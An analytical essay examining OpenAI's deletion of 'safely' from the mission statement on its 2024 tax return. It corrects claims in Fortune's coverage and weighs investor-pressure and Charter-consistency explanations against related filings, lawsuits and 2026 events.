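The most important mistake is the claim that "safely" had been on every return since 2016, which Gioino's own list of wordings contradicts. OpenAI added the word in its 2022 return and removed it two returns later. The mistake makes the deletion look like the end of a founding commitment that had lasted eight returns. The claim would have been correct for "safe AI technology," which was on all eight returns before 2024. That phrase is a better basis for Fortune's argument, because OpenAI had kept it through four rewrites and a change of business model.

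The headline's count of six is a much smaller slip. Gioino apparently counted the original wording as a change.

The claim about tax exemption probably comes from confusing the nonprofit with the business. On its 2024 return, OpenAI's nonprofit answered "No" when asked whether it had dissolved and ceased operations. Charity Navigator, whose page on the nonprofit includes alerts from March 2026, lists it as a 501(c)(3) organization. The nonprofit also filed a return for 2025, after the one Fortune called the last, and the New York Times story that Slashdot quotes is about that later return. The business had been in for-profit companies since 2019, so it had no charity status to lose in the restructuring.

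The nonprofit's new name added to the confusion. Some commentators speculated that the OpenAI Foundation had become a private foundation, a type of charity that usually gets its money from one or a few sources and must follow stricter rules. Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* why it still qualifies as a public charity. Even if the commentators had been right, Fortune would have been wrong, because private foundations are also tax-exempt under section 501(c)(3).

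The claim about control comes partly from Ebrahim, who in The Conversation equated the 26% stake with the loss of nearly three-quarters of the nonprofit's control, but also noted that the Foundation appoints all the company's directors. A shareholder's share of the profits can differ greatly from its power over the board, as it does at OpenAI. The nonprofit also hadn't owned the other 74% before the restructuring. For 2024 it reported only a small investment interest, plus a right to profits above the caps.

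Gioino also wrote of "investors now on the board." Ebrahim had made a weaker claim, that investors in a late 2024 funding round wanted OpenAI to become a company in which they might have board seats.

### Profit over safety

Ebrahim saw the edit as an explicit signal that OpenAI was putting its profits ahead of the safety of its products. There is a good deal of evidence that OpenAI was becoming more commercial. In late 2024 it raised $6.6 billion, which would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional for-profit business without caps on investors' returns. SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment two months after the restructuring. Ebrahim also warned that a public sale of shares would increase the pressure to make money for shareholders. OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for one in June 2026 (AP, 2026).

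This reading explains why the words about safety and the clause about financial return disappeared together. It also fits the removal of the clause about distributing AI's benefits evenly, which investors might not have liked. Ebrahim also cited a report by the technology outlet Platformer that OpenAI had disbanded its "mission alignment" team. Disbanding a team is a more direct sign of a company's priorities than editing a tax form, but OpenAI could have moved the work elsewhere, so the significance of the change depends on what happened to the team's staff and projects.

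Investor pressure explains the timing of the deletion less well than it first appears. OpenAI raised the $6.6 billion in October 2024, but the return Altman signed the following month still included both "safely" and "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return." Microsoft's investment grew from $1 billion in 2019 to more than $13 billion by 2024, and partway through that period OpenAI made the statement stronger on safety by adding "safely." If investors' money did lead OpenAI to remove safety from the statement, it took years to have that effect.

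A desire for profit doesn't explain some of the other cuts either. OpenAI also deleted the claim that AI could have a "profound, positive impact on the world," which no investor would have minded. It kept the phrase "safely benefits humanity" in the accomplishments text of the same return. Three weeks before Altman signed it, OpenAI had agreed to a rule that forbids the company's directors to consider shareholders' interests in decisions about safety. A company that wanted to free itself from safety commitments would presumably have put more effort into resisting that rule than into removing a word from a tax form.

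"Explicitly" is therefore too strong, but a more modest version of Ebrahim's argument is easier to defend. The Audit Committee and the full board reviewed the return, and apparently nobody with the power to keep a reference to safety thought it worth keeping. The directors may have been indifferent, or they may have thought the new sentence already implied safety.

A comparison with other companies gives Ebrahim some support. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a report for the AI Now Institute, observes that the leading AI companies all claim to benefit humanity. Google DeepMind's mission is "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity." Anthropic's certificate of incorporation commits it "to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. Neither uses the word "safely," so its absence from OpenAI's mission is not unusual. But both include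 "responsibly," which OpenAI cut in the same edit, and OpenAI's new sentence has no equivalent. (Of course, a company can call itself responsible without being so.)

### A match with OpenAI's other documents

A more innocent explanation is that OpenAI replaced an outdated statement with the mission it used everywhere else. The new wording had been in the Charter since 2018 and, nearly verbatim, in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation since 2020. Unlike Ebrahim's reading, this explains the exact wording of the new statement. It also explains why OpenAI replaced the whole text, including parts that had nothing to do with safety or money.

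The restructuring could then explain the timing without any change in priorities. Under the agreement with California, the new company had to have the same mission as the nonprofit, as stated in the nonprofit's certificate. OpenAI's lawyers must have been familiar with that requirement in the fall of 2025, and anyone who compared the certificate with the previous year's tax return would have seen a different mission on the return's first page.

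OpenAI has continued to use the sentence, including at the start of the public policy agenda it published on June 3 (OpenAI, 2026). Safety is the first of the agenda's policy priorities, with separate parts on the most advanced models and on young people. It would be odd to treat a sentence that OpenAI uses to introduce safety policy as a rejection of safety in another document.

However, a wish for consistency doesn't explain why OpenAI waited so long. After amending its certificate in 2020, it completed at least four returns with a different mission, and on one of them it added a word that made the difference larger. Whoever wanted the documents to match in 2025 also overlooked the accomplishments text, which still contained the old phrase and is on the same page as one of the two mission lines.

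The notice OpenAI gave to investors and employees includes the word "safe" in the mission. OpenAI could have used that wording on the return, which would have kept safety in the mission and still matched an existing document. The match with the Charter shows where the new words came from, but not why OpenAI accepted a version that left safety out.

### Tax paperwork

One can also argue that the edit hardly matters, whatever the motive. It changed no director's duties, and OpenAI did not have to notify either attorney general. The form also shows signs of haste, since the new 13-word statement still omits the apostrophe in "OpenAIs", as the 2016 return did.

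If removing "safely" meant OpenAI cared less about safety, adding it to the 2022 return should have meant it cared more. None of the three reports treated the addition that way. Ebrahim did not discuss it, and Willison noted it as the only significant word to change that year.

Withdrawing a promise can be worse than never making it, because people may have relied on it. An engineer, for example, might have taken a job at OpenAI partly because of its stated commitment to safety. But that engineer would more likely have read the Charter or the company's website than its tax return, and both still include a commitment to safety.

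The size of the edit weakens the paperwork explanation. The easiest option was to copy the previous year's statement, as OpenAI did for 2017, 2019 and 2023. For 2024 somebody chose to replace it, and a committee of independent directors then reviewed the result. The deletion may also have a small legal effect. If lawyers cited the 2022 and 2023 returns to show that OpenAI's legal purpose includes safety, the other side could now answer that the board had since approved a return without the word. The lawyers would then presumably cite the accomplishments text instead.

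The deletion could have had either motive even if it had no legal effect, since a company can make an unimportant edit for a bad reason. The evidence best fits somebody replacing an old statement with the standard sentence during a restructuring, when the clause about financial return had become especially awkward. It doesn't show whether anyone discussed removing the words about safety. Drafts of the return or minutes of the Audit Committee might show this, but the law does not require the nonprofit to publish either.

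### OpenAI's response

None of the three reports quotes anyone at OpenAI answering a question about the deletion. Gioino wrote that OpenAI had addressed the change when it announced the restructuring, and quoted a passage that begins "We rephrased our mission." In it, OpenAI said it had planned to achieve the mission "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI and share the benefits with the world." It added that the words had changed "to serve the same goal—benefiting humanity."

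The passage seems to be about a much earlier change. OpenAI had described its plan in these terms in March 2019, when it announced its capped-profit company. OpenAI was most likely explaining how its public mission had developed since 2015, not why it rewrote line 1 of a tax form in 2025.

The passage still helps OpenAI a little, because it supports the claim that the new statement's wording is old. But in the passage, OpenAI gave the mission together with its plan to build *safe* AGI, which the return leaves out.

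Both Ebrahim and Gioino also quoted OpenAI's website, where the company calls its mission "the most important challenge of our time" and says it requires advancing AI's capability, safety and positive impact simultaneously. OpenAI clearly states there that safety is necessary, but doesn't specify which should come first if capability and safety conflict.

Ebrahim replied that it would be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety when neither organization's mission explicitly mentions it. That concern is reasonable when applied to the main purpose in the certificates, but the deletion did not create the problem, since the nonprofit's main purpose had been the same since 2020. Ebrahim also acknowledged that the restructuring terms could help keep people safe, including by letting a committee of the nonprofit's board halt a release. Those terms stayed in force after OpenAI changed its tax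 form.

### The mission's wording in court

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, well over a year before Altman signed the new statement, so the deletion was not part of his original case. At the 2026 trial, Musk's lawyers made an argument about promises to early donors. The sentence about open sharing that OpenAI cut from its 2018 return would have been more useful to that argument than "safely." The court did not decide what any version of the mission required.

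California's lawsuit of November 2026 is about safety, but it relies on OpenAI's specific assurances and not on its mission statement.

People suing over harm from ChatGPT might still cite the returns. If the harm happened before November 2025, the deletion would not help OpenAI much, because the latest return at the time described the mission as AI that "safely benefits humanity." But they would have to prove that the product was defective or that OpenAI had been careless, and a sentence on a charity's tax return is poor evidence of either.

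### OpenAI's conduct in 2026

OpenAI's later conduct supports both its critics and its defenders. Critics can point to two news reports listed in Charity Navigator's alerts for March 2026. The BBC reported that OpenAI changed its deal with the US military after a backlash, and NPR reported that OpenAI's robotics leader resigned over concerns about a Pentagon AI deal. Defenders can point out that Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher, was appointed to the nonprofit's board in September. But *OpenAI Report Card* argues that the appointment looks more like a public relations move because it came during an uproar over OpenAI's safety protocols.
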